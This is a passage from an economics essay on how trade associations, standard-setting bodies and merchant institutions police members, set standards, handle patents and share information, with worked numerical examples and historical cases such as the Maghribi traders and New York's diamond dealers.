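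Even an association that can easily monitor its members may prefer not to. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a self-regulatory organisation, a body such as the New York Stock Exchange to which the government delegates part of its rule enforcement. The organisation decides how often to investigate members for fraud and how heavily to punish them. In the model, it investigates too little because it serves its members.

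It is not obvious why honest members would want lax policing. Suppose, as a simplified illustration, that a broker could steal 64 from a customer. An investigation always exposes the theft, and a thief who is caught returns the money and loses his fee, F. If the organisation investigates a share p of all cases, an honest broker earns F, while a thief earns F + 64 with probability 1 − p. Honesty therefore pays only if

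F ≥ 64(1 − p)/p.

Competition cannot push the fee below this level, because customers know that a broker who charged less would do better by stealing. An investigation costs 100, and customers pay for it.

| Share of cases investigated, p | Lowest fee that keeps brokers honest | Average cost of investigations | Customer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 192 | 25 | 217 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 50 | 114 |
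| 0.8 | 16 | 80 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Customers would choose to investigate 80% of cases. Brokers earn more when investigations are rarer, and if the service is worth 220 to a customer, their organisation can investigate as few as 25%. No broker steals at either rate, but customers must pay more to keep brokers honest when investigations are rarer. A shortage of proven frauds is therefore weak evidence that an association polices its members properly.

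A government that can step in changes the organisation's choice, even if its own investigations are more expensive. Suppose each government investigation costs 256. Raising p slightly saves customers 64/p² in fees per unit of p, which is more than 256 whenever p is below 0.5, so the government would add its own investigations until p reached 0.5. Since the fee will fall to 64 whoever investigates, the brokers' organisation raises p to 0.5 itself rather than leave the work to a more expensive investigator. Without the government investigating anyone, the customer's total cost falls from 217 to 114, most of the way to the ideal of 96.

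This matches DeMarzo and colleagues' finding, as described in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, that even inefficient oversight can largely offset members' market power. A laboratory experiment reported in the same paper supports the prediction. The threat of investigation has to be credible, though. If a government investigation cost 1,024 in the example, the organisation could keep p at 0.25 without provoking one.

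More investigations by an association do not always benefit customers either. In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (2007), DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty add a customer's ability to punish poor results by taking her business elsewhere. This can hurt an honest agent who was unlucky, so agents would rather face an investigation, which penalises only those found to have cheated. But investigations are costly, and they can replace the threat of lost business even when that threat served customers well.

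The government behind the threat may not make good rules either. *Allocating Law-Making Powers* models when states delegate regulation to producers, and finds that self-regulation becomes relatively more efficient as populism, political polarisation and uncertainty about how institutions will work increase.

### Standards that forestall a law

Firms may also adopt a standard to prevent a stricter one from being passed. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett assume that consumers must spend resources to act politically. Firms can deter a political campaign by restraining themselves enough that it is no longer worthwhile for consumers.

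Suppose a law would make an industry cut its pollution by 10 units. Each unit cut is worth 10 to the public and costs the firms 5, and a campaign for the law would cost the public 40. If the firms do nothing, the public campaigns and has a net gain of 60. If the firms voluntarily cut 6 units, the law would add only 4 more, worth 40, which is no more than the campaign would cost, so the public has no reason to campaign. The public still gains 60, and the firms spend 30 instead of 50.

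In this case, the voluntary standard is weaker than the law but leaves the public no worse off, because it saves the cost of the campaign. The public gains more when its threat to campaign is more credible. If a campaign cost 90, the firms could prevent it by cutting a single unit. The comparison also assumes that the public judges the voluntary cut correctly and that the firms keep to it. If people mistook a cut of 3 units for one of 6, they would call off the campaign and gain only 30. They would also lose if the firms abandoned the standard once the threat of a campaign had passed.

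Voluntary programmes appear to weaken demand for laws. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, published in the American Political Science Review, reports experiments in which relatively modest environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter regulation. The experiments do not show whether these people were right to be satisfied or accepted too little. The programmes' effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined, which gives firms a reason to act through an association. It also means that a standard is most effective at heading off regulation when it is an agreement among all competitors, the kind that antitrust authorities have most reason to examine.

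De Bettignies and Robinson describe settings in which firms lobby for inefficient rules and then profit from behaving better than those rules require. Whether this good conduct raises or lowers welfare depends on how much it costs to capture the political process. Maxwell and colleagues' argument is much less reassuring if the firms helped to make the law worse.

### Committees and market races

Many standards concern compatibility, and firms often struggle to agree on any such standard. Two firms may both want a common plug, for example, but each wants its own design to be chosen. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares a market race, in which a firm commits irrevocably to its own technology and hopes the other follows, with a committee, in which the firms talk before either commits.

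A race is faster than a committee, where each firm holds out for the other to give way, but the race can fail if both firms commit at once. Suppose a common standard is worth 4 to the firm whose technology wins and 2 to the other, and both get nothing if their technologies end up incompatible. Each round of delay reduces these values by 10%. If both firms follow the same strategy, the race takes a little over one round on average, fails 37% of the time, and is worth 1.84 to each firm. The committee takes about five rounds on average, always succeeds in this simple version, and is worth 2.10 to each firm.

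Making time more valuable favors the committee over the race. If each round of delay reduces payoffs by 50%, the committee's value rises to 2.44 and the race's falls to 1.53, because firms on the committee give way sooner while those in the race are more likely to commit to incompatible standards. Farrell and Saloner likewise find that the committee does better even after allowing for the value of speed.

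They also find that a committee works better when its members can still go ahead on their own. The threat of a unilateral move can break a deadlock, so requiring members to wait for consensus may slow the process without improving the outcome.

Delay also depends on how much each firm has at stake. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes a later model by Farrell in which two sponsors each know the quality of their own technology and wait for the other to give up. The better technology eventually wins, but strong vested interests prolong the contest. A rule limiting what the winner can earn from its patents shortens the contest.

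### Lenient and strict standard-setting bodies

A firm that needs an endorsement for its technology can often choose which standard-setting organisation to ask. Some organisations favour the technology's sponsor and others its users. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) shows that the most lenient organisation is not always the sponsor's best choice, because its approval may not persuade users to adopt the technology.

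As Chiao and colleagues restate the model, users get a benefit of

U = a + b + c

from a standard, where a is its known attractiveness compared with the alternatives, b is its hidden quality, and c is the value of any concessions, such as a cheap licence. Concessions reduce the sponsor's profit, π. The sponsor chooses a body and a concession, the body learns b and decides whether to endorse, and users then decide whether to adopt. The body endorses the standard if U + απ is at least zero. The weight α measures how far it favours the sponsor, and users know its value.

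Suppose b is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 10, and the sponsor's profit is 10 − c²/2. The sponsor's best choices are then:

| Known attractiveness, a | Concession, c | Weight on the sponsor, α | Chance of endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 2 | 0.5 | 40% |
| −1.5 | 1 | 1 | 95% |

The sponsor of a weaker standard goes to a stricter body and makes more concessions, because users need more convincing. The sponsor of a stronger standard can choose a friendlier body that endorses almost everything it receives. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence that a body approves proposals without scrutiny, since sponsors may be bringing it strong proposals.

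This depends on users knowing how biased each body is. If they couldn't tell a lenient endorsement from a strict one, sponsors would prefer the lenient body however good their technology was. Endorsements would then lose their value, as unlabelled quality does in Leland's model. *Certifying New Technologies*, an extension of the model, concludes that a body can certify effectively only if it gives enough weight to users' interests.

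This pattern also depends on having many bodies to choose from. Chiao and colleagues find that it can reverse when there are only a few. A sponsor-friendly body may have to demand large concessions to make weak technologies acceptable to users, while a user-friendly one asks for little to attract strong technologies. A strict rulebook therefore does not prove that a body favors users.

Lerner and Tirole are sceptical of regulating this choice. In their model, regulation cannot improve on private decisions for mildly attractive standards, and partial regulation reduces welfare for attractive ones.

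### Patents inside a standard

Choosing a technology for a standard can make the patents on that technology far more valuable. Hold-up means demanding more for a patent after others have committed to a standard that needs it. According to the US Department of Justice's *Collaborative Standard Setting and Patents*, the danger arises once the standard-setting body has chosen the technology and others have incurred sunk costs, which they can't recover.

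Suppose a device sells for $100. Its maker spends $25 per device on tooling in advance and $60 on parts and labour later. The maker would earn a profit of $15 per device with patented technology A, before royalties, and $13 with technology B, which is free. Before anyone chooses a standard, A's owner can charge at most $2 per device, because makers would otherwise use B.

Now the industry adopts A, and the maker pays for its tooling. A device based on B would no longer work with everyone else's. The maker will keep producing as long as $100 covers the $60 it still has to spend plus the royalty, so the owner can demand up to $40. Even if the two sides split the $40 equally, the $20 royalty leaves the maker losing $5 per device. A maker who foresees this will not invest in the standard.

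Something like this may have happened with a design for computer circuitry called the VL-Bus. Its standard-setting body approved it in 1992 after members certified that they knew of no patents it would violate. According to Chiao and colleagues, the FTC alleged that manufacturers had sold 1.4 million computers using the design before Dell, a member, began telling them they were infringing its patent. Dell settled in 1995 and agreed not to enforce the patent against them.

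#### How weak and strong patents do damage

Suppose inventing A cost its owner the equivalent of $1 per device. At any royalty between $1 and $2, both sides are better off using A than B. If courts readily block sales of infringing devices, the owner can threaten to sue and demand far more than $2. If courts rarely enforce patents, device makers can use A and pay less than $1, and inventors have little reason to develop such technologies or offer them to standard-setting bodies.

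Buyers of technology can also act as a cartel. Sidak, an economic consultant, warns that manufacturers inside a standard-setting body may collude to force royalties down. He argues that scholars and officials have not seriously considered whether this is a bigger problem than hold-up. Lerner and Tirole (2014), in *Standard-Essential Patents*, see a similar danger when a body negotiates prices before it picks a technology. Even a balanced body will press owners to accept low royalties in exchange for including their technology in the standard.

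The theory of hold-up is contested. Galetovic and Haber (2017), in *The Fallacies of Patent-Holdup Theory*, argue that it confuses seizing the return on someone's past investment with using monopoly power to raise the market price, which they consider incompatible, and that its predictions fail empirical tests. The distinction matters in practice because a monopoly price also affects manufacturers who have not yet invested, while hold-up affects those who already have.

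#### What a fair-licensing promise does

Most standard-setting organisations require patent owners to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The promise is meant to keep the royalty near what the owner could have obtained before the standard existed. In *Apple v. Motorola* (2012), which Lerner and Tirole quote, Judge Posner began calculating a FRAND royalty from the cost of a licence just before the patent became essential. In the device example, that cost is at most $2.

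However, the promise rarely includes a price, and the two sides often disagree about what is reasonable. Contreras (2019) points out in *Much Ado About Hold-Up* that an owner may still seek more than the value of its technical contribution, and that a manufacturer may have little choice but to include a widely adopted standard. The promise can also be hard to enforce. Chiao and colleagues note that members often signed only a general statement, or nothing at all, and that courts could turn to patent, antitrust or fraud law when contract law was not enough.

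Lerner and Tirole argue that uncertainty about later royalties also distorts the design of the standard. Manufacturers who control the choice may select a free technology over a better patented one. Patent owners who control it may leave out a useful feature because its patent would give one more company a claim on the royalties. Once a patent is essential to the standard, it can be worth as much as any other essential patent, however little it adds.

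Lerner and Tirole propose that each patent owner independently announce a maximum royalty before the standards body decides. In the device example, A's owner could promise to charge no more than $1.90, and makers would then choose A. They show that such caps reproduce the outcome of competition before the standard is set. But they expect few bodies to require caps voluntarily, because patent owners would take their technology elsewhere, so they suggest making the procedure mandatory. Boone (2023), in *Price Commitments in Standard Setting under Asymmetric Information*, studies the case where makers know more than the owner about their own profits, and finds that price commitments can improve the structure of royalties as well as restrain their level.

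#### When joint pricing lowers the price

With some standards, competitors should also set a price together. Suppose a standard needs three patents with three owners, and the number of licences sold is 12 minus the total royalty. If each owner sets its own royalty, it ignores the sales the other two lose when it charges more. Each charges 3, for a total of 9, and together they earn 27. If they license the patents as a single package, called a patent pool, they charge 6 and earn 36, so makers pay less and owners earn more.

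If the patents were substitutes, so that makers needed only one, competition would push royalties towards zero and the same pool would be a cartel. Authorities therefore require pool members to remain free to license separately, which lets them undercut a pool that charges too much. Lerner and Tirole warn that this safeguard is much weaker after a standard is set, because the standard may have turned substitutes into patents that everyone needs.

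### What happens when legal enforcement strengthens

The effects of stronger enforcement depend on which law is being enforced. DeMarzo and colleagues model a public investigator directly, and Maxwell and colleagues model the threat of a new law. Most of the other predictions below are inferences from models without a court or agency.

| Problem | Legal change | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden quality | Buyers can more easily recover money for bad work | Fewer low-grade sellers stay, so a private minimum matters less |
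| Lax self-policing | The government can investigate more cheaply | The association investigates more, and members earn less |
| Standards that forestall a law | The public can obtain a law more easily | Firms adopt a stricter voluntary standard |
| Rival technologies | Patents on each technology become stronger | Sponsors have more at stake, and committees take longer |
| Choice of forum | Courts enforce concessions to users more reliably | Sponsors of weak technologies can win users over more easily |
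| Patents in a standard | Patents become stronger, but licensing promises do not | Royalties rise, and makers avoid patented technology |
| Patents in a standard | Courts hold owners to their licensing promises | Royalties stay closer to their level before the standard |

The effect of antitrust enforcement is harder to predict because it depends on how precisely an authority can tell one standard from another. In the example with three grades of seller, an authority would raise the total gain from 400 to 500 if it blocked only the high minimum, but would reduce it to 100 if it deterred sellers from setting any minimum.

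Antitrust law can also prevent firms from agreeing on a standard that would forestall legislation. In the pollution example, the public would then have to campaign for a law, and would still gain a net 60. The firms would spend 50 instead of 30, so they would bear the whole cost of the stricter antitrust policy. But if each member of the public left the campaign to others, no law would pass, and the firms would have had no reason to offer a voluntary standard.

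## Histories and surveys of associations where courts are weak

Under the lobbying model, associations do the most good where property is insecure, because they then campaign for protection that also benefits outsiders. Most of the historical evidence concerns the stronger claim that merchants can replace missing courts with their own rules and punishments. Historians disagree about whether medieval merchants did so. The modern cases are better documented, and in them public authorities affect how private ordering works even when they do not enforce the contracts.

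### The Maghribi traders

A merchant in the eleventh-century Mediterranean who sent goods overseas depended on an agent to sell them. The agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. The economist Avner Greif argued that the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants, solved this problem without courts. His evidence came from the Cairo Geniza, a store of letters and other documents in a synagogue. In Greif's account, as Klein (2008) summarises it in *Did Avner Greif Misread the Geniza Documents?*, the traders relied on close social ties, repeated dealings and careful records, with no central coordination.

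In Greif's account, the whole group punished an agent who cheated one merchant, which made the threat much larger. Suppose an agent earns 5 a year from each of 20 merchants and could steal 40 from any one of them. If only the victim drops him, he takes eight years to lose as much as he stole, whereas if all 20 drop him, he loses 100 in the first year.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, re-examined the documents and concluded that none of Greif's examples shows that such a coalition existed. They found that the Maghribis used formal legal mechanisms and went into business with people outside the group. In the published version of their article, they write that the traders enforced long-distance agency agreements through the legal system, but accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that contributed to informal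 enforcement.

In his reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), Greif maintains that the law had only a marginal role in controlling agents and that many of the legal actions his critics cite had nothing to do with trade. He calls their evidence anecdotal and says his own analysis covers all the available primary sources.

Counting the documents can show which method the traders mentioned or used more often, but not which one kept agents honest. An effective threat rarely has to be carried out, so a small number of recorded boycotts or lawsuits is weak evidence that the coalition or the courts were ineffective. The partnerships with outsiders seem more damaging to Greif's account, since merchants who could trust outside agents did not need a closed coalition to do so, though they could still have relied on reputation.

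Even if Greif is right, the Maghribi traders provide only indirect evidence about associations, because a network without central coordination has no officers who could sell favours or abuse a power to expel members.

### The law merchant and the Champagne fairs

Collective punishment works only if people know whom to punish. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) show that traders who seldom meet the same partner twice can keep one another honest if they trade often and know how everyone has behaved. Gathering that knowledge in a large community would take far too much effort, so their model adds a judge who keeps records but cannot seize anyone's goods. They drew on the "law merchant", the commercial rules that medieval merchants are said to have developed for themselves, and on the fairs of Champagne, which were central to European trade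 in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries.

Each trade in the model goes through these steps:

1. Each trader can pay a fee, Q, to ask whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. They trade. If both are honest, each earns 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner makes a loss.
3. The victim can appeal to the judge at a cost of C, but only if he made the query in step 1.
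4. The judge, who in the basic model is always right, orders the cheat to pay damages of J.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. If he refuses, the judge records the unpaid judgment.

Honest traders refuse to deal with anyone who has an unpaid judgment. The system keeps everyone honest if

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

Here f(J) is the cheat's cost of paying J, including any value lost in moving his assets, and δ is the weight he gives to his next trade relative to the present one. The left side is the value of staying in business. If this is less than f(J), the cheat will leave without paying. The judgment must also cancel the gain from cheating and cover the victim's cost of appealing.

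In one example from Milgrom and colleagues, cheating brings in 7 instead of 1, a query costs a third, an appeal costs 3, and half of any payment is lost in transfer. The cheat must pay 6. The victim receives 3, which covers his appeal but none of his original loss. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, future trade is worth two thirds times nine, or 6, so the cheat is just willing to pay. If δ fell to 0.8, perhaps because he visited the fairs less often, his future trade would be worth only 2.7 and he would leave without paying.

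The rule about queries also deals with free riding. A trader who checks his partner's record helps to deter cheating against everyone else, so he would normally leave the checking to others. Because he cannot appeal unless he has made a query, he checks for his own protection. Olson thought large groups needed this kind of selective incentive. The queries also give the judge an income when there are no disputes.

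The judge may be the system's weak point, because he could threaten to record a false judgment against an honest trader who refuses to bribe him. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some such threats because a judge's reputation for honesty is worth money to him, but they do not try to cover every kind of extortion.

The account has held up less well as history. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs, not private judges or guild-like bodies. An article reposted by Naked Capitalism (2015) says that the fairs had no private judges and describes a dedicated public court instead.

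This finding removes the best-known example of merchants supplying the law themselves, but it does not refute the model, which works equally well if the judge is an official. Milgrom and colleagues mention that a local lord could appoint the judges and tax the transactions he registered. A public court in Champagne might also have needed the threat of exclusion, because it would have had trouble collecting from a merchant who had gone home. Edwards and Ogilvie attribute both the rise and the decline of the fairs to the policies of the public authorities. If they are right, long-distance trade grew there because of good government rather than merchants' ability to do without it.

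### Merchant guilds

Rulers could also threaten merchants. Milgrom and colleagues describe merchant guilds as protecting traders away from home, and as protecting local traders from foreigners who might cheat them and never return. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast later developed the idea that guilds protected traders abroad. A ruler who robs one foreign merchant loses little if only that merchant stays away, but loses much more if a guild keeps all its members away.

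Such an embargo is hard to maintain because the few merchants who ignore it can earn unusually high profits. The guild therefore needs strong control over who trades and where, and it can use the same control to keep out competitors. Ogilvie emphasises this use in her histories of European guilds, arguing that guilds restricted entry and obtained exclusive privileges from rulers in return for money and support.

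Greif accepts part of this for later periods. *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms* (Richman, 2009) cites his judgement that the German Hansa, a league of northern merchants, at first helped to enforce contracts but later became a monopoly that held back trade. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about the early guilds.

The Hansa's history resembles the lobbying model, in which associations move from campaigning for rights to rent-seeking. But it would look much the same if the Hansa's merchants had wanted a monopoly from the start and took centuries to become strong enough to get one. Separating the two explanations requires knowing how guilds treated outsiders when rulers were most dangerous. If guilds already excluded other merchants then, the protection they won did much less for the wider economy than the model assumes.

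### New York's diamond dealers

The diamond trade relies on private ordering in a city with working courts. Dealers often sell on credit or hand stones to a broker, so the person holding a diamond often does not own it. Diamonds are easy to carry, almost impossible to trace and valuable everywhere. A court can rule against a dealer who flees with diamonds, but it can seldom recover them.

The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described the dealers' alternative to the courts in a 1992 study, *Opting Out of the Legal System*, on which Richman draws. The Diamond Dealers Club in Manhattan had about 1,800 members when Richman wrote, and they handled more than 95% of the diamonds imported into the United States. Its by-laws specify which words make an oral agreement binding and which scales determine a stone's weight. Members must take disputes with one another to a panel of fellow dealers rather than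 to court.

The panel announces only who lost, the date and the amount owed. A member who pays stays in good standing. If a member doesn't pay, the club expels him and hangs his picture in the trading hall with a caption about the unpaid award. The world's 22 other diamond exchanges post the picture too. The by-laws don't forbid members to deal with him afterwards, but a dealer who did so would damage his own reputation.

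This is close to the law-merchant model, except that a photograph replaces the judge's register. Still, one stolen packet of stones can be worth more than years of commissions, and a dealer near retirement has little future trade to lose. Family and religious ties help deter such theft. A dealer can pass a good name on to his children, and most club members come from observant Jewish communities whose synagogues give honours to respected members and withhold them from others. The club also punishes false accusations. In a case Bernstein reports, a dealer who had wrongly accused another of stealing a stone had to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to charity.

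The system works partly because it is hard to enter. Someone without family or community connections has no reputation to lose, so dealers will not give him credit. Palanpuri Jain merchants from India gained about 10% of the New York market, but they brought a close community of their own. An industry whose members are large companies, with changing managers and shareholders, would have to find a substitute for these ties.

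Richman argues that the dealers' networks have lasted for centuries because they are better than the alternatives, not because they are protected from competition, but longevity seems weak evidence for this. He quotes Chaim Even-Zohar, an industry analyst, who says the cartel supplying rough diamonds had long assured everyone's profits and so stifled enterprise. In the law-merchant model, higher profits from future trade make exclusion a stronger threat. The cartel may therefore have helped keep dealers honest, at the expense of people who bought diamonds.

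The diamond trade fits the prediction about insecure property only if one measures security separately for each type of transaction. A New York dealer is well protected as an office owner but not when he sells on credit. A single measure for the whole economy would group him with the firms that no longer need an association for protection.

### When the punishment is a boycott

Dealers who jointly refuse to trade with a defaulter are competitors shutting someone out of the market, and Richman points out that American courts have traditionally treated such a boycott as illegal per se. The Supreme Court has since narrowed the rule, and in 1998 referred only to "certain" boycotts, but the club's market power makes it an obvious target for antitrust claims.

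A court might still find an agreement among the club's members, even though the by-laws leave them free to deal with anyone. A dealer who turns down a profitable sale to an expelled member acts against his own immediate interest, unless he expects the others to refuse as well. Courts can treat such a refusal as evidence of a tacit agreement, especially where competitors can easily tell one another whom to avoid. In a 1914 case about lumber retailers, the Supreme Court found that circulating a list of wholesalers who sold directly to consumers was enough to break the law. The photograph on the wall serves much the same purpose as that list, because without it, or something like it, the dealers would not know whom to punish.

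The club could also argue that it only punishes people who break their contracts. An association of fashion designers made a similar argument in 1941, after boycotting shops that sold copies of its members' designs. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether the boycott was reasonable and said that competitors could not combine to police copying, even if copying was unlawful.

Richman thinks courts should accept "court failure" as a justification and judge these boycotts under the rule of reason. He compares three ways of organising the trade. Public courts leave the market open to newcomers but can't protect credit sales. A large firm can guard its stones, as mining and cutting companies do, but its employees have less reason than independent dealers to search for the buyer who values a particular stone most. Private ordering protects the stones and preserves the dealers' incentive to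 search, but it excludes outsiders. He considers this trade-off worthwhile for diamonds.

He admits that the boycott isn't strictly necessary, since the dealers could merge into one firm. His argument therefore requires courts to ask whether a restraint is the cheapest workable solution, which is a harder question than whether a joint project needs it. It also requires them to notice when an association uses a justified power for something else. Richman gives three examples from the club's own history:

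- After the Second World War, the club condemned members who dealt in German diamonds and posted their names. Most members were refugees or had lost relatives to the Nazis. The Justice Department sued in 1952, and the club pleaded no contest and added a ban on illegal restraints of trade to its by-laws.
- Martin Rapaport, a dealer, began publishing a weekly list of diamond prices in 1978, which many members thought too low. The board later expelled him under a rule against statements that reflected badly on a member's integrity. He sued for $55 million, and the FTC opened an investigation into whether dealers were obstructing the publication of prices. The club readmitted him in a settlement in 1986.
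- Brett Stettner, a jeweller from Texas, gave a club member a 25.4-carat diamond and had trouble getting it back. The member wanted the club's arbitrators to hear the case, and the club's chairman, who had a separate dispute with Stettner, testified on the member's side. A New York court kept the case and ordered the diamond's return.

Bernstein drew the reassuring conclusion from the Rapaport affair that the industry's norms work only when they reflect information the market values. Richman is less confident, and his caution seems right, because Rapaport's list was popular with subscribers before the board expelled him, and he returned only after a lawsuit and a federal investigation.

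In all three examples, a public authority or court limited what the club could do. New York judges usually uphold the club's arbitration awards, but they have overturned one because an arbitrator had communicated privately with one side. The dealers no longer depend on the courts to collect debts, but outsiders and dissidents still need the courts.

### Markets in Lagos

Histories of private order usually cover groups that survived long enough to leave records, so they are less likely to include associations that robbed their members until the members left. Grossman's survey of Lagos markets partly avoids this problem. Many of the markets stand on land designated for markets, which normally can't be used for anything else, so a badly run market can last longer than it might elsewhere.

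She set out to explain differences like those between the associations in Oke-Arin, a market specialising in wine, and Ladipo, one specialising in spare car parts. Each market has about 1,000 traders, mostly of one ethnic group, and a powerful association. Oke-Arin's association settles disputes, treats customers' complaints impartially and sometimes confiscates bad wine from its own members' shops. Ladipo's association charges customers and traders a toll each time they enter, and spreads humiliating rumours about traders who oppose it.

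Grossman argues that a strong association behaves well when it needs its members' help against the government. Local officials want revenue from the markets, and the association's leaders can resist by threatening protests or a block vote, but only if the traders support them. Traders won't support leaders who rob them. Disputes also give officials a reason to step in, so the leaders settle quarrels and warn traders about dishonest partners. Where officials leave a market alone, a strong association needs its traders less and can extort from them. A weak association cannot maintain order in either case.

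For the published study, Grossman chose her 1,179 traders at random from more than 50,000 shops in the 199 markets, according to Good Authority, a political science site. A 2016 draft drew on 1,878 traders in 269 markets, 68 market leaders, and revenue collectors from 55 of the city's 57 local governments. She compared markets under more and less interventionist local governments, and markets on land where officials had different rights to intervene.

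In the draft, Grossman reports that strong associations were less likely to extort where the state interfered, and that politically active associations were more likely to have institutions that support trade. Leaders who held office for life were no less likely to extort than other leaders. This fits poorly with the law-merchant model, in which the prospect of future business helps keep the judge honest. Grossman suggests a leader may have other businesses and so care less about the market's long-term income.

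The comparisons do not prove that interference causes good behaviour, because officials looking for revenue may prefer markets that are already orderly and prosperous. The comparison by type of land helps address this problem, since an association probably has little influence over who owns the land under its market. Good traders might also move to good markets. Grossman expects this to be rare because changing markets is difficult and outsiders know little about conditions inside. But a survey of current traders misses those whom a bad association has already driven out of business.

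Another difficulty is that market leaders and politicians may collude. Grossman acknowledges this in the appendix to the published article and cites earlier research suggesting that collusion makes private predation worse. An official who takes a share of the toll does not threaten the leaders who collect it. The result therefore applies only to officials who oppose the association, and they may be hard to distinguish from its partners in a survey.

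The published article adds that an association can threaten politicians more easily when its traders do not compete with one another. This limits how far the Lagos evidence applies to industry associations, whose members usually compete. A lack of competition also cannot fully explain Oke-Arin and Ladipo, since each market specialises in one kind of product.

The Lagos survey fits the lobbying model fairly well if predatory officials are what make property insecure, because strong associations did most for trade where officials interfered. It does not fit if the cause is weak courts, because traders throughout the city face the same unreliable legal system and their associations behave very differently. Ladipo also contradicts the model's assumption that members always gain because they are free to leave, since a trader there would have to give up his shop and his regular customers to escape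 the toll.

The two accounts also differ on reform. In the lobbying model, fewer demands from officials would make property safer and increase trade. Grossman's argument implies that the same change could leave traders worse off if the courts stayed weak, because the leaders of a strong association would no longer need the traders' support.

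## Cartel records and experiments on communication among competitors

The diamond dealers' club keeps its members honest by circulating a photograph of anyone who has not paid his debts. Competitors who want to keep prices high similarly need to find out who is selling below the agreed price. An association that collects sales figures can help them do so, but it can also help members plan production, which is the purpose associations usually claim. *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms* (Kirby 1988) reports a survey of 64 trade associations, of which 24 ran an information exchange. Eight of those gave the totals only to firms that took part.

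### How buyers can gain

In Kirby's model, each firm decides how much to produce with only a rough estimate of demand. The association combines the estimates and returns the result to the contributors, who then choose their output independently. The industry produces the same amount on average as it would without the exchange, but its output follows demand more closely.

Buyers gain when output follows demand because their benefit grows with the square of the quantity they buy. If the benefit is half the square, buyers get 50 from an industry that always makes 10 units. If the industry instead makes 12 units when demand is strong and 8 when it is weak, they get 72 or 32, an average of 52 if the two are equally likely. Kirby finds that buyers always gain on average when firms share information.

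Firms themselves may lose. Each benefits from a better estimate, but its rivals' estimates improve too, and everyone now expands at the same time. Sharing pays only if costs rise steeply enough to make it expensive to produce the wrong amount. Kirby assumes that making x units costs dx² and that each extra unit on the market lowers the price by b. Profits then rise if

4d(b + d) > b²(n − 1)(nG + 1),

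where n is the number of firms and G, between 0 and 1, is the accuracy of one firm's estimate. With b = 1 and G = 0.5, d must exceed 0.37 when there are two firms, 1.44 when there are five and 3.21 when there are ten.

Clarke (1983) studied firms with constant costs, which gain from sharing data only if they also collude. On that assumption, any data exchange looks suspicious. Kirby's result weakens the suspicion where costs rise steeply. But steeply rising costs also make a cartel easier to discipline, as in Levine and colleagues' model, so the innocent and collusive explanations are both most plausible in the same industries.

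The benefit to buyers also depends on how firms compete and on what they share. Vives (1990), in *Trade Association Disclosure Rules, Incentives to Share Information, and Welfare*, finds that sharing information about demand raises the total gain to buyers and firms when firms choose how much to produce, but lowers it when they choose prices. A firm that sets prices can respond to news of strong demand by charging more. In Shapiro (1986), *Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly*, firms share information about their costs, and every firm in the industry wants to take part. Profits rise but buyers lose, because rivals now know to cut back when low-cost firms expand, so total output varies less.

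Vives also compares two disclosure rules for industries in which no single firm can influence the market. Firms have a reason to contribute data if only contributors see the results, but not if everyone does, because a firm can then read the totals without revealing its own data. If an authority requires publication, firms may therefore contribute nothing. Governments often collect industry statistics themselves, and Kirby suggests that this may make firms share information, for consumers' benefit, that they are unwilling to share through an association.

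### How the same figures help a cartel

A cartel member who secretly cuts his price gains until the others notice. Suppose he earns an extra 10 a month until then and loses 4 a month for a year afterwards. If the others learn of the cut from reports after one month, he gains 10 and loses 48, but if the figures are five months old when they see them, he gains 50 and loses 48, so cheating is profitable. Old figures are therefore much less useful to a cartel, though a firm can still use them to compare its year with everyone else's.

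Combining the figures hides which firm cheated, but firms can sometimes still tell that one did. A firm that normally makes 20% of the industry's sales and finds that it made only 15% last month has reason to suspect a rival's secret discount. If there are only two firms, each can subtract its own sales from the total and learn exactly what the other sold.

Competitors cannot verify a statement about next month's price as they can a record of past conduct, but they can use it to settle on one price among many. In *Communication and Market Sharing*, Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020) let experimental firms exchange either "hard" information (verifiable facts about past conduct) or "soft" information (unverifiable statements about future conduct). Hard information raised prices slightly, while soft information raised them substantially. This suggests that limits on discussing future conduct matter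 at least as much as the age of the data exchanged.

### Lumber and flooring

The US Supreme Court drew a similar line in two cases about wood. It condemned a data exchange in *American Column and Lumber* in 1921 and allowed one in *Maple Flooring* in 1925. Genesove and Mullin (1999), in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, describe how the two arrangements differed:

| | *American Column and Lumber* | *Maple Flooring* |
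|---|---|---|
| What members reported | Each sale, every week, with its price and buyer | Quantities sold, costs, past prices and stocks |
| What the association passed on | The reports in full | Summarised or masked figures |
| Who received them | Members | The trade generally |

Unlike flooring makers, lumber producers could see which rival had sold to which customer and at what price, so they could have identified a price-cutter within days.

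The facts may not fully explain the different outcomes, because official opinion had also changed. Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, promoted trade associations throughout the 1920s. After the lumber ruling, his department collected industry data itself and for a time acted as a clearing house for associations' figures, which protected the firms from prosecution. In *Maple Flooring* the Court accepted that sharing information "tends to stabilize trade and industry". Stability is a weak defence on its own, since a cartel also wants stable prices.

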